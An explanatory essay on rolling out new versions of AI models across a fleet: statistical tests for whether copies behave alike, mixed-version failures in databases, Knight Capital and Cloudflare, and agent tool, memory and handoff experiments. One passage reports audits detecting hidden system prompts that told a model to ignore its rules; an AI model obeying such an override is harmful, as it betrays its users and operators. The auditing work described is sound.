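Two copies of a model can behave differently even when the entire product is identical, as a bug in Claude Code showed. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, which gives the model access to its reasons for earlier steps. To save money, engineers wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn as well. The model became forgetful and repetitive, but only in sessions that had once been idle for more than an hour.

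In the definition of agreement in behaviour, the input *x* is everything the model reads, including the system prompt, the conversation so far and any notes the product has stored from earlier sessions. Two copies can agree perfectly for every *x* and still treat two users differently because the users' histories differ. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a related problem, which OpenAI's coding team encountered when it investigated complaints about its assistant, Codex. The report attributes the problem to a combination of small faults and gradual changes in behaviour, with no single large fault found. Some of these followed from new features such as compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that it can continue.

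Stored text can also outlast the version that wrote it. If version 1 saves a false note about a customer at hour 30 of the example rollout, a copy running version 2 may read that note at hour 100. The fleet agreed at hour 72, but loading new weights does not correct the note.

### Testing whether two copies behave alike

Nobody can compare two copies on every possible input, so researchers compare samples. In a two-sample test, they give both copies the same prompts, measure how far apart the two sets of answers are, and calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference.

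Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. The distance between two copies is then:

(average similarity within copy 1) + (average similarity within copy 2) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

If the copies behave alike, answers from different copies are as similar as answers from the same copy, and the distance is zero apart from sampling noise. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected quantization and hidden watermarks with a median power of 77.4%, at a false alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 answered differently from the weights Meta had published.

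*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found the same test less reliable. Its power stayed below 20% against quantized versions of smaller models, and differences between serving programs could cause false positives when comparing two instances of the same model.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare a service with a trusted copy. They send each of 100 prompts once to the service and 100 times to the trusted copy. For each prompt, they rank the service's answer among the trusted copy's answers by how predictable its words are. If the service runs the same model, these ranks should be spread evenly.

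The test easily detected hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its rules. It detected 4-bit quantization less reliably and mostly missed 8-bit quantization. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same three models on two types of Nvidia chip, the test detected a difference in 6% to 9% of trials, close to the 5% expected by chance. Different hardware therefore need not noticeably change a model's behaviour.

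Zhu and colleagues also found a case where a real difference was trivial. The test from Gao and colleagues flagged one company's copy of a Mistral model in every trial because the company's software left out the space at the start of each answer. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the copy in only 21% of trials.

Comparing copies with one another avoids the need for a trusted copy. *Forty Questions* (2026) puts 96 questions with one-word answers to 104 services offering 14 open models, four times each. It then compares each service's answers with the pooled answers of other companies serving the same model. The audit took 36,918 requests and cost $7.20. An operator could do the same with its own copies, but would miss any fault that all of them share.

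Testing the fleet as a whole is much weaker than testing particular copies. In the first stage of the example rollout, 100 prompts to the public service would yield about one answer from version 2. Larger samples help. *You've Changed* (2025) compares large collections of text and can detect a change in the proportion that each of two models contributed. It is easier for the operator to send prompts directly to the copies it wants to compare.

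*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) instead tests for differences between customers, by asking each of several chatbots the same questions about social bias from three accounts at roughly the same times. Accuracy on these benchmark questions did not differ significantly between accounts, with *p*-values between 0.08 and 0.98. A large difference in accuracy on those questions is therefore unlikely, but the accounts could still have reached copies that differed in other ways.

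### Comparing token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, which allows a much more sensitive comparison. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" several times and ask for one token in reply. For each token *i*, they average the logarithm of its probability at two different times, giving *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ. With *n* tokens in all, their measure of change is:

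*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

They tested this on 290 altered versions of five small models, some of which differed from the original by a single step of further training. They scored each method by the probability that it rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their method scored 0.915, a test based on multiple-choice mathematics questions scored 0.878, and the test from Gao and colleagues scored 0.670. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 with their method, against $332 and $146 with the others.

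They then checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, which they could not confirm independently. Two of the companies they contacted declined to give details, though one of the two said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 appeared to affect models with published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. They found none on the 19 OpenAI services they followed.

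Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach through one large gateway return probabilities, so in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* they developed a method that needs only the text. They search for prompts on which two candidates for the first token of the answer tie for the highest score. At a temperature near 0, an unchanged model picks each about half the time, but even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and it then picks one of them nearly every time. With five such prompts and three answers to each, the method scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models, and hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year.

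Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues followed 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. In the most striking case, which the company's public change log confirms, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion, so customers who kept asking for the old model by name got the new one.

These methods show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. They can also miss changes that do not affect the first token, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

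### Inputs on which only the new version fails

Statistical distance is a poor guide to practical consequences. Gao and colleagues compared it with differences in accuracy on programming problems and found only a moderate correlation (*R*² = 0.392). An operator who wants to know whether an update will hurt users needs a measure based on whether the model succeeds or fails at tasks.

The simplest is the share of inputs on which the old version succeeds and the new one fails. Engineers call these cases regressions, or negative flips. If *L* is that share and *G* is the share on which the old version fails and the new one succeeds, then:

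new accuracy − old accuracy = *G* − *L*

A new version of a model can be more accurate overall and still fail on many questions that the old version answered correctly. Suppose version 1 answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and version 2 answers 920. Version 2 might answer all of those 900 correctly, or it might fail on as many as 80 of them. Those 80 failures would be a serious problem for a customer whose work depends on those questions.

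A new version can also give fewer harmful answers overall but still give them to some requests that the old version handled well. In the example rollout, a request that only version 2 mishandles goes wrong 1% of the time on the first day and every time from hour 72, when the rollout is complete and the copies no longer disagree.

Random variation can look like new failures. Suppose two identical copies each have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. If each answers every question once, the second will fail where the first succeeded on 9% of the questions on average (0.9 × 0.1). The operator should therefore also compare the old version with itself, and treat only failures above that baseline rate as evidence of new ones. Repeating each question many times and comparing success rates is more precise but takes more compute.

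### What "all copies are on version 2" establishes

If an operator reports that every copy is on version 2, the meaning depends on what the version label covers. If the label records only the model's name, the report establishes very little, as customers of the redirected Mistral model discovered. If the label covers weights, serving code, system prompt and settings, and the operator has checked every copy, the report means that no copy is still running version 1 and that any remaining differences have some other cause.

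A copy's output also depends on the chips, the compiler, the routing, the load on each copy, and the histories and notes that users bring. Even a complete version label would not have revealed Anthropic's compiler fault, which depended on batch size and on whether debugging tools were running. The label also doesn't show whether version 2 fails where version 1 succeeded.

To support a claim that the copies behave alike, the operator has to provide test results from each hardware platform and specify the prompts, the number of answers and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. A finding of no difference is weak evidence if the test had a power of 20%, because such a test misses a real difference four times out of five.

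## Failures that appear only while old and new versions run together

An operator can test two versions separately, find both acceptable, and still see failures when they run side by side. Similarly, driving on the left or the right is safe when everyone uses the same side. But if a country let each driver choose when to switch, there would be collisions until the last driver had switched.

A staged rollout can therefore cause harm in two ways. The new version may be bad by itself, so the harm grows with its share of the traffic and continues after every copy has it. Or both versions may be acceptable alone but cause harm when they run together, which can start when the first copy is updated and stop when the last one is.

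If a fleet fails more often while running both versions than it would running either one alone, that is a sign that the versions are interacting. Suppose a fraction *h*₁ of tasks goes wrong when every copy runs version 1, and *h*₂ when every copy runs version 2. If a single copy handles each task from start to finish and the copies share nothing, a fleet that sends a share *p* of its tasks to version 2 fails at the rate (1 − *p*)*h*₁ + *ph*₂, which always lies between *h*₁ and *h*₂.

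Copies running different versions can interact in three ways: they can message each other, read data that the other version stored, and take turns on one task. A fleet that only answers isolated questions does little of this, but AI agents, which call tools, keep notes and work on one task for hours, do all of it.

### Upgrade failures in ordinary distributed systems

The most detailed evidence on mixed versions comes from ordinary software. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examines 123 failures reported in eight widely used systems, including the databases Cassandra and HBase, the file system HDFS and the messaging system Kafka. The study includes only failures that need an upgrade to occur, not bugs that would also appear in a fresh installation of the new version.

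Of these 123 failures, 82 (67%) were catastrophic, meaning that they affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures of every kind in a partly overlapping set of systems. Testing missed most of them. Of the 112 reports that named the versions involved, 70 (63%) dated from after the new version's release.

Zhang and colleagues found their cases by searching bug trackers for the word "upgrade", so they may have missed problems that engineers solved by restarting everything and never reported. Only 7 of the 198 failures in the earlier study's random sample were upgrade failures. The figures are good evidence that upgrade failures tend to be serious, but they don't measure how often upgrades fail.

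About two thirds of the failures (77) arose because two versions made incompatible assumptions about the same data. In most of the others, the upgrade procedure interfered with normal operation. In HDFS, for example, a program writing data waits 30 seconds for a machine that announces a restart. An upgrade usually takes longer, so the program marks the machine as permanently bad and stores fewer backups of whatever it writes next. This could happen even if the new software behaved exactly like the old.

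#### Messages between versions

About 40% of the 77 incompatibilities involved messages, and these failures occur only while both versions are running. In one Cassandra upgrade, developers changed the format of an identifier in the messages that machines use to keep one another informed. When a machine on the old version received such a message, it began to update its table definitions, could not read the identifier, and got stuck. Soon every machine on the old version was stuck, and the cluster stopped working.

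Zhang and colleagues group this case with failures whose symptoms occurred only during the rolling upgrade and went away when it finished. They count 18 such failures in their text and 16 in their table of symptoms. On either count, all were catastrophic, and according to the table 10 were found after release. None corrupted stored data. These are the purest examples of failures caused by mixing versions, yet a guarantee of eventual agreement would have held. The service failed most of its users during the upgrade, but the machines ended up on one version and the service recovered.

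Both versions may also be able to read a message but interpret it differently. In a Kafka case, an old client sent a newer server a request to store some information for the "default" length of time. The newer server interpreted "default" as meaning that no expiry time was needed and left that field blank. But the rule for requests from older clients used the field, so the server failed. About a third of the incompatibilities were differences in interpretation like this one. In the rest, one version could not parse what the other had written.

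#### Stored data

The other 60% of the incompatibilities involved stored data, where the damage can outlast the upgrade. When one new version of HDFS loaded a snapshot from an older version, it restored the files but skipped an internal index that the old format lacked. It later saved its own snapshot without the index. The next attempt to load that snapshot failed, and every file was lost.

Stopping the whole service for the upgrade does not prevent this, because the new version still has to read the data the old one stored. Rolling back may not help either. In one failure that Zhang and colleagues discovered, Cassandra 4.0 crashed while starting up on certain old data. Before crashing, it wrote log files that the previous version could not read, so the operator could run neither version.

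For stored data, the mixture of versions lasts until no copy will ever again read data in a form it misunderstands, which can be after the last copy changes version. Google's engineers had to design around a related hazard in their F1 database, where servers using two table layouts could corrupt a shared index.

#### How hard these failures are to find

Most of these failures are easy to reproduce by running two versions together. More than 80% need only two consecutive major or minor versions, none needs more than three machines, and close to 90% happen every time, without special timing. Tests missed them because standard test frameworks run one version at a time. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that runs a system's existing tests during an upgrade, and it found 20 new failures in four systems. But it triggered only 5 of 15 known failures chosen at random.

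Han, P C and colleagues (2026) went further in *UpFuzz* by generating the tests automatically. Their program runs unusual sequences of commands on the old version, upgrades the system, and checks whether the new version returns the same data. It found 15 previously unknown data-format bugs in the latest stable releases of Cassandra, HBase and HDFS. Six of them crash the cluster and four lose or corrupt data. By publication, developers had confirmed eight of the bugs and fixed three.

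Han and colleagues use as their running example an older Cassandra bug that no test of a single version would reveal. A user creates a table with two rows, deletes a column, and asks for the first row. Cassandra 2.2 and Cassandra 3.0 each correctly return one row when run alone. But if version 2.2 stores the table and version 3.0 reads it, the same request can return both rows.

Han and colleagues tested only upgrades in which the whole system stops and restarts, so their results don't cover messages between old and new machines running at the same time. The 15 bugs they found are evidence that mature, heavily tested software still has faults in how it reads old data.

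### Knight Capital, August 2012

The best-known mixed-version failure happened at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the sequence of events:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a trading routine called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
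2. In 2005, Knight moved the function that counted how many shares of an order had already traded. Power Peg relied on that count to know when to stop. Nobody retested it.
3. In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. "Yes" now meant that the order belonged to the new programme.
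4. From July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked.
5. On August 1, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
6. Seven servers then handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth took the flag in its old sense, started Power Peg, and went on sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' requests.

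In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with billions of dollars' worth of stock positions it had not meant to take, and closing them cost it more than $460 million. It later agreed to pay another $12 million to settle charges that it had lacked adequate safeguards (SEC, 2013).

Neither version would have caused this failure alone. With the old code on all eight servers and no flagged orders, Power Peg stayed dormant, as it had for nine years. With the new code on all eight, the flag would have had only one meaning. Power Peg had been broken since 2005, but the fault could do no harm until another part of the system began to use the flag in a new way. Running old and new versions together can therefore trigger a fault that was harmless during years of normal operation.

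Knight's attempted fix made the problem worse. While the orders were pouring out, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. All eight servers now agreed on the old version, but they were incompatible with the systems that sent them orders. Flagged orders were still arriving, and they now triggered Power Peg on those seven servers too. To make the rollback safe, Knight would have had to stop the flagged orders first.

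Agreement can remove a failure caused by mixing versions only if it covers everything that writes or reads the shared signal. In an AI fleet, that can include tools, stored notes and customers' programs as well as the copies of the model.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

The Cloudflare outage of November 18, 2025, involved a machine-learning model, though not a language model. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses the model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model reads a file that lists its input features. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains how that file went wrong.

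A query on a cluster of database machines produced a new copy of the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare quickly sent each copy to its whole network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began gradually changing the cluster's access permissions. The change let users see the details of some underlying tables that had been hidden. The query did not specify a database, so on an updated machine it listed many features twice. The resulting file exceeded the 200-feature limit in the software that reads it, and the software crashed.

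While the cluster was only partly updated, the outcome depended on which machine ran the query. An updated machine produced a bad file, and the network failed. Five minutes later, a machine with the old permissions might produce a good file, and the network would recover. Engineers had rarely seen an internal fault behave like this, and at first they suspected an attack. The company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time.

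Eventually the change reached every database machine, all of them produced the bad file, and the network stayed down. Engineers stopped the files at 14:24, put an older file in place by hand, and had most traffic flowing again by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

The fully updated cluster was worse than the mixed one, in which some of the files were still good, so mixing versions was not the only hazard. The mixture did harm by making the cause harder to identify. A monitor that tracked only whether the database machines agreed would have shown steady improvement while an intermittent failure became permanent.

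Cloudflare was also moving customers to a new version of its traffic-handling software, and the same bad file affected customers on the old and new versions differently. On the new version, visitors got error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people. An engineer who looked only at error pages would have missed these wrongly blocked visitors.

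### What carries over to language models

Researchers have demonstrated all three kinds of interaction in language models, mostly in experiments published in 2026. A correct tool call can change meaning when it reaches a different version of the tool, one model can misuse another's notes, and changing models partway through a conversation or task can alter the result. None of these experiments follows a real fleet through a staged rollout, and most pair models that differ more than two successive versions usually would. Any estimate of how often or how badly mixed AI fleets fail is still inferred from ordinary software.

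In the sample from Zhang and colleagues, 70% of upgrade failures had obvious signs such as crashes. Failures between versions of a language model may be harder to notice. A language model can find some interpretation of almost any text, so unfamiliar input from another version is less likely to crash it and more likely to be misinterpreted while the model carries on.

#### Tool calls

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes the closest parallel to Knight's flag. An agent reads a description of each tool, then writes a call consisting of the tool's name and some arguments. Other software chooses which running copy of the tool carries out the call. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, an ordinary call does not record which version of the description the agent read.

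Between versions 1.3 and 1.4, GitHub's tool for creating code repositories switched from requesting a public repository to requesting a private one when a call doesn't specify which. Kim and Kang ran two copies of each version behind a load balancer that chose among them at random. Whenever a model had read the new description and its call reached an old copy, the tool requested a public repository. The model had made no mistake, and the call was valid under both versions.

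The mismatch went away when the load balancer kept each session on one version. It also did no harm when the call explicitly asked for a private repository. But agreement among the tool's copies did not fix the problem. In another test, Kim and Kang delayed calls, as if awaiting a person's approval, while a Kubernetes rolling update returned every copy to version 1.3. All the copies then agreed, but every delayed call still produced a request for a public repository.

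Comparing tool descriptions would not catch every such case. Kim and Kang found two releases of a database tool that look the same to a model, although the older one will change data in a mode that is supposed to be read-only. Their tests used real releases, but they recorded the effects locally and exposed nobody's code. The tests changed the tool's version rather than the model's, but a fleet in which half the copies have an updated tool description would face the same problem.

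#### Shared memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions, and during a rollout, copies on the old and new versions may read and write the same notes. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, summarise 48 invented histories as notes. Each model then answered questions from its own notes and from the other's.

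Qwen answered 47.2% of the questions correctly from its own notes but only 33.9% from Llama's. Llama scored 37.6% with its own notes and 47.5% with Qwen's. Most of the difference arose because Llama's notes preserved less of the evidence. But that can't explain all of it, because Qwen scored lower with Llama's notes than either model did with its own.

The average over both directions was close to zero, and Goyal and Ray warn against relying on it. Their warning matters for rollouts because new copies in a mixed fleet read old notes while old copies read new ones. An operator who tests only whether version 2 can use version 1's notes has tested one of the two directions.

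The format of the memory made a large difference. When both models had to record facts in a fixed structure, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", changing which model wrote the memory shifted accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The structure suited these questions unusually well, but the result fits the experience of database engineers, who have fewer problems when both versions follow an explicit format.

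Goyal and Ray also tested a half-finished upgrade of a search index. The index stores each passage as a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a new version of the indexing model produces numbers that aren't comparable with the old ones. Accuracy was 42.6% with the old index, 54.5% with the new one, and 47.5% when half the entries were old and half new. The mixed index was better than the old one and only about a point below the midpoint of the two, so mixing the versions caused little extra loss. The greater danger is that nobody notices the mixture, because both kinds of entry have the same length and the system reports no error.

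*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), a study of coding agents, is more encouraging about shared memory. It found that notes from a different model were consistently better than no notes, although a model's own notes worked best. It attributes the benefit to general lessons about the working environment, which do not depend on the model. *MemCollab* (2026), by contrast, found that simply handing one model's memory to another can reduce performance, because useful knowledge comes mixed with the first model's own biases. These results are compatible, but in a rollout the alternative to mixed notes is usually notes from the same version, and mixed notes tend to work less well than those.

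*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) reports that notes GPT-6 Astra had written about robot tasks helped other models perform the same tasks. But because GPT-6 Astra always closes the robot's gripper fully on an object it has lifted, its notes didn't mention this, and models without the habit did not learn it. Two versions of a model can differ in the same way, with each leaving out of its notes whatever it does by habit.

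#### Conversations and tasks that change hands

A busy platform spreads one user's requests over many copies, so during a rollout different versions can write successive parts of the same conversation. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of switching models mid-conversation for nine models in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. One model wrote every answer except the last, a second wrote the last, and the researchers compared the result with a conversation the second model had written throughout.

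On a test of following accumulated instructions, switching models changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. Across two tests, 34 of 144 pairings showed a statistically significant change, compared with about seven expected by chance. Some changes were improvements, usually because a stronger model had given a weaker one a good start. On the other test, which asks questions about a passage, the last model could check earlier answers against the passage, but Khraishi and colleagues suggest that it sometimes stayed consistent with those answers instead. Switches among GPT-5 models made almost no difference on that test, which is reassuring for small updates.

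Handing over a long task is harder. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through software repairs and let a stronger or weaker model from the same company finish. The table compares these results with those for notes and conversations.

| What changes hands | First model alone | Second model alone | Mixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
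| Notes, Llama to Qwen | 37.6 | 47.2 | 33.9 | Goyal and Ray |
| Notes, Qwen to Llama | 47.2 | 37.6 | 47.5 | Goyal and Ray |
| Questions on a passage, Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash | 77.8 | 78.6 | 77.1 | Khraishi and colleagues |
| Instructions, GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.2 | 43.4 | 47.5 | 42.9 | Khraishi and colleagues |
| Coding, Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7 | 79.2 | 69.2 | Ganz and colleagues |
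| Coding, Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 | 65.6 | Ganz and colleagues |
| Coding, GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 58.7 | 83.7 | 67.5 | Ganz and colleagues |

Scores are out of 100 and comparable only within a row. Three of the seven mixtures score below both models alone. The first is a clear case, but the Gemini and GPT-5 margins are small enough that chance could explain them. In coding, the mixtures score between the two models, as they would if mixing only averaged their performance.

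A repair that Haiku began and Opus finished cost $1.61 on average, more than Haiku alone ($0.40) or Opus alone ($0.72). Discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus would have cost less, at $0.90, and solved more tasks. Much of the expense came from the full record of Haiku's work, which Opus had to process at every step. When Opus received only the edited files, it solved more of the tasks (72.4%) at about half the cost. When Opus began and Haiku finished, removing the record made the results worse, because Haiku benefited from seeing how Opus had approached the problem. With the two GPT-5.6 models, a repair handed over with the full record cost more than the weaker model alone and less than the stronger one. But when the stronger model, Sol, received only the edited files, the repair cost slightly more ($0.50) than Sol alone ($0.47).

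Some of the loss in a handover would occur even if both copies ran the same version. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent and had another copy of the same model take over. Given only the files, the second copy needed a median of 99 steps and solved 46.4% of the tasks, compared with 41 steps and 52.5% when given the full record of earlier work. To measure how much loss a mixture of versions adds, an operator should therefore compare handovers between versions with handovers between copies on the same version.

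These experiments switch models only once. In a real rollout, an agent that calls the model hundreds of times could switch back and forth between versions throughout a task, unless the load balancer keeps it on one of them. The single-switch results do not show whether the damage would then build up or each version would correct the other's mistakes.

#### Teams of agents

When several agents work together, each may run a different version of the model, the tools or the software that connects them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists this as a risk. For example, one agent may use an old description of a tool while another uses the new one, so they disagree about which arguments the tool takes. The list does not measure how often such failures occur.

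*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts problems reported by users into categories, one of which is version incompatibility. In one report, an upgrade of Flowise, a program for building agents, stopped a user's existing agent workflows from running. This failure was in the ordinary software around the model, where the findings on databases apply most directly.

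Such teams are hard to test because their components can be combined in so many ways. A team with *N* components has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so a team with 10 has 45, before counting the versions of each component. Database engineers can reduce the work by testing only consecutive releases, which would expose most of the upgrade failures in the sample from Zhang and colleagues. This shortcut is less certain to work for AI agents, because operators can update an agent's parts on separate schedules, and a combination that lasts only a few hours may never have had its own release number.

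## How long copies disagree and how much harm that allows

The harm done by a fleet running mixed versions depends on how long the versions coexist, how much traffic the fleet handles during that time, and how often each version or pair of versions fails. An operator can estimate all three.

### Measuring the lag

The simplest measure of how long copies disagree is the time until the last copy updates, which is 72 hours in the example rollout. A single late copy can greatly increase this time. If one copy in 1,000 stayed on version 1 for another 30 days, the time would grow from 3 days to 33, even though that copy would answer only one request in a thousand.

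The average wait is less sensitive to stragglers. In the example, 10 copies update immediately, 90 wait 24 hours, 400 wait 48 hours and 500 wait 72 hours, for an average of 57.36 hours. The straggler would add only 43 minutes. But because a copy can be months behind without raising the average much, an operator also needs the distribution of version age, which is the share of copies whose version has been out of date for more than a day, a week or a month.

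Users notice an outdated copy only when it answers them, so the most direct measure is the chance that a request meets one. Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums*, worked out this chance for databases. If *N* machines store an item, *W* of them have its latest value, and a read consults *R* machines at random, the probability that the read misses the latest value is:

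*p* = C(*N* − *W*, *R*) / C(*N*, *R*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For an AI fleet *R* is 1, so the formula reduces to *p* = 1 − *f*, where *f* is the updated share of the fleet. At hour 30 of the example, *f* is 0.1, so a request has a 90% chance of reaching the old version.

In a working database, *p* falls quickly as the new value spreads. Bailis and colleagues used message delays at two large internet companies to estimate "*t*-visibility", the chance that a read finds the new value *t* seconds after the write. One system took 45.5 milliseconds to reach a 99.9% chance of an up-to-date read with spinning disks, and 1.85 milliseconds with solid-state drives. Another took 202 milliseconds, which its operators might accept because the same settings cut the slowest response times by 81%. The example rollout lasts more than a million times longer than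 that. Databases that tolerate stale reads therefore work well partly because their copies disagree only very briefly, which is not the case for a fleet of AI models.

A copy can also be several versions behind. If each update reaches its own random set of machines and spreads no further, the chance that a read misses all of the last *k* versions is *p*^*k*, where *p* is the chance that it misses any one of them. With three machines, if each write goes to one machine and each read uses one machine, a read finds the latest version a third of the time and one of the last ten more than 98% of the time.

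This result depends on the operator choosing copies independently for each release. Suppose an AI operator releases a version every day and each reaches 10% of the fleet before the next one replaces it. If the operator picks the copies at random each time, 27% of the fleet runs one of the last three versions. If the same canary group always goes first, only 10% does, and the other 90% falls another day behind with each release.

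A user may see a problem fixed and then see it return, because under random routing at hour 30, 9% of consecutive pairs of requests go to version 2 and then to version 1. Sending each user to the same copy prevents this for as long as that copy keeps running. Database engineers use the term "monotonic reads" for the guarantee that a client never gets an older value than one it has already seen.

### Fleets that never agree

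These measures assume that the update eventually finishes. Some updates never finish, because the developer starts another one first or does not control every copy.

Many developers let business customers pin a version, so that software the customers have tested keeps getting the same model. A customer whose work depends on questions that only version 1 answers correctly has good reason to pin it. The fleet then stays mixed until the developer retires the old version or the last customer switches to the new one.

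Customers move to new models quickly on average. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports a half-life of six weeks for models in data from Vercel, a company whose gateway connects developers to hundreds of models. The data describe customers' choices among models rather than updates to one fleet, but they give a rough idea of how long some traffic stays on an old model. If that traffic kept halving every six weeks, about 6% would remain after 24 weeks and 0.25% after a year. On a service with a million requests an hour, 0.25% is still 2,500 an hour.

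Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep running them, and the developer cannot update or recall those copies. Open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens that passed through Vercel's gateway in August 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). The companies that host these models can install a corrected version, but each decides whether and when to do so. A developer could still promise eventual agreement among the copies on its own servers, but this would leave out most of the copies that people worried about misuse care about.

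Overlapping updates can also keep a fleet from agreeing. If each rollout takes *D* hours and a new one starts every *i* hours, an average of *D*/*i* rollouts are under way at once. If *D* always exceeds *i*, the copies never all match. Similarly, Bailis and colleagues point out that each new write to a database restarts the time measured by *t*-visibility.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, updates its model fast enough for this to matter. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training the company's coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions to the version in service. A full cycle of collecting reactions, adjusting the weights, running tests and deploying the result takes about five hours. If each update took 72 hours to roll out, as in the example, a company on this schedule would have about 14 updates in progress at any time. Cursor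 instead deploys each update quickly, which shortens the period when users have different versions but leaves less time to notice a fault before every user has it.

Even if every developer kept its own copies in agreement, customers would still mix models. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index*, high-volume workloads on the company's gateway use more than 30 different models on average.

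### How long real updates take

Robotaxi recalls give unusually exact dates. Each car runs its own copy of the driving software, and companies report safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) even when a software update corrects them. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, fixed cars that misjudged the movement of towed vehicles (NHTSA, 2024) and cars that could fail to avoid poles (NHTSA, 2024). Its later recalls cover cars that collided with gates and chains (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025), passed stopped school buses (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), and drove into freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The rival company Zoox recalled cars that wrongly expected other vehicles to pull out of driveways (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, 2025).

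| Company and fault | Cars | Fix released | Every car updated by | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, towed vehicles | 444 | December 20, 2023 | January 12, 2024 | 23 |
| Waymo, poles | 672 | May 29, 2024 | June 6, 2024 | 8 |
| Waymo, gates and chains | 1,212 | November 7, 2024 | December 26, 2024 | 49 |
| Zoox, driveways | 270 | April 16, 2025 | April 17, 2025 | 1 |
| Waymo, school buses | 3,067 | November 5, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | 12 |
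| Waymo, freeway construction | 3,871 | June 16, 2026 | June 29, 2026 | 13 |

Fleet size does not explain the differences, since Waymo took 49 days to update 1,212 cars in 2024 and 13 days to update more than three times as many in 2026.

An earlier update, dated August 20, 2025, had caused the school-bus fault by changing how Waymo's cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars then classified themselves as blocking a priority vehicle and drove past a bus whose stop arm was still out. Waymo had deployed the update broadly by mid-September, and the first known incident was on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and the fix began to reach cars on November 5. Waymo knows of 12 related traffic citations, the last on November 14, nine days after the rollout of the fix began.

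In the gate and chain recall, the last listed collision happened on December 11, 2024, 34 days after the fix was released and 15 days before the last car received it. Slow updating may have contributed to this collision, but the dates do not prove it, because neither recall notice gives the car's software version and the fix reduced the chance of such collisions without eliminating it.

After November 17, every Waymo car had the school-bus fix. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 of the company's vehicles because most of the known violations had come after the company reported the fix complete, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). Violations therefore continued even though every car had the same corrected version. The counts do not show that violations became more frequent, because the period after the fix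 was much longer than the period before it.

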